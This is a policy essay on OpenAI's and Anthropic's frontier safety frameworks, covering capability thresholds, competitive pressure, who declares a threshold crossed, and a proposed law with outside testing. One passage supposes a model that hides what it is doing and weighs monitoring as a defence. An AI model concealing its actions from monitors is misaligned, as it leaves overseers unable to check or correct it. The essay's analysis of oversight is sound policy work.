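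For biology and cyber, much depends on what a company must show before it may continue. OpenAI wants the requirements at the first limit to focus on whether people can monitor the model. This would help against a model that hides what it is doing, and probably against some misuse. But a company could build an excellent monitor while hospitals still lacked masks and most power companies had not installed security patches. Also requiring the company's biological and cyber safeguards to be ready for the abilities expected before the next limit would address the problem directly and fit OpenAI's general principle.

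Pachocki's proposal is so far a suggestion about the form an agreement might take. He set neither a first limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Perplexity also doesn't capture gains from training a model to reason, so a company could stay within the limit and still cross a danger threshold.

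### If competitors don't stop

A company that slows down alone may only lose its lead to a less careful rival. Suppose it is three months ahead of its nearest rival, measured at the baseline rate of progress. It can stop for three months before the rival catches up if the rival advances at that rate, but for only six weeks if automated research has doubled the rival's pace.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both address this problem. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. It must judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, disclose the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Besides its promise for when it is ahead, Anthropic says it will match or exceed its competitors' efforts, and delay its own work until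 it does, if every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If some competitors are careless and Anthropic has no clear lead, neither promise applies, though it says it would still strongly consider a pause.

That last case looks the most likely. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". Shared rules would reduce this disadvantage if companies could check that others followed them.

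Competition is a much weaker reason to avoid the less disruptive responses. A company can retest its models, warn a government and start work on safeguards without slowing down, and its own models become less dangerous whether or not its rivals do the same. Better security also protects its lead. Competition is mainly an argument against halts, waiting periods and restrictions that drive customers elsewhere.

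Amodei considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and companies can develop it safely. Critics quoted by Common Dreams think his plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Democratic Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. If other countries went along with it, a ban would settle how fast AI should advance beyond that level. It would do less about biological and cyber risks, because a model that people can control may still help an attacker. OpenAI has already rated models High in biology and Critical in cyber.

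### Who decides, and how late?

All of these responses require someone to declare that the threshold has been crossed, and at present the company does so. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff makes a recommendation and the leadership accepts or rejects it, with oversight from a board committee.

The more a company has to do once a model crosses a threshold, the more reason it has to avoid concluding that one has. OpenAI could rate GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI research while taking on almost no extra work, but a Critical rating would oblige it to halt until it had specified safeguards for that danger, as its framework already required for cyber. If a High rating also required new biological tests, a warning to the government and a waiting period, OpenAI might have been slower to declare it. Anthropic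 has a related problem, because outside review becomes mandatory only after Anthropic itself decides that a model has crossed the threshold. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review sooner.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a legal framework that would take part of the decision away from companies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that qualified outsiders would test models for cyber, biological weapons and loss-of-control risks, and for automated research that could accelerate them. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would report serious security incidents within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months. Since the same law would cover all four areas, an agency could use a result in AI research to demand new tests in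 the others, though the proposal doesn't appear to require this.

The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Faster research would gradually undermine the compute condition, because equally capable models would need fewer operations. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and if they become 27 times as efficient, it would take about 3.7 × 10²³. Anthropic expects the compute needed for dangerous models to fall. It suggests reviewing the conditions at least yearly and eventually replacing the compute figure with a measure of ability.

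Writing detailed rules early is also risky. Amodei explains that Anthropic used to favour laws that required only transparency, because rules written before the dangers were clear could impose pointless work and miss the most important risks. A statute that fixed the waiting period at 60 days could have the same problem if a good biological evaluation took 80. Lawmakers could instead let an agency set the length and require it to explain its choice.

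Outside judges would still be too late if they waited for the thresholds companies use now. Models had already passed several biological and cyber levels before OpenAI declared the High level for AI research, and doubling the pace of progress removes half of the remaining time before Anthropic's threshold even applies. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible.

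A company could tie the less burdensome responses to the measured pace instead of to a declaration that a threshold has been crossed. It could retest every domain and revise the dates it gives governments once its best estimate reached 1.3 times the old pace, start its slowest safeguards at 1.5 times, and keep waiting periods and halts for a doubling or more. False alarms at the lower levels would then mean some extra work for evaluators and a few letters, and nobody would have to decide whether a model counted as a superhuman researcher. METR's central estimate for Anthropic would have set off all of these steps, and even the low end of its range would have set off the retesting. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the AI research threshold, so it was not required to take any of these steps, although it chose to delay its next model anyway.
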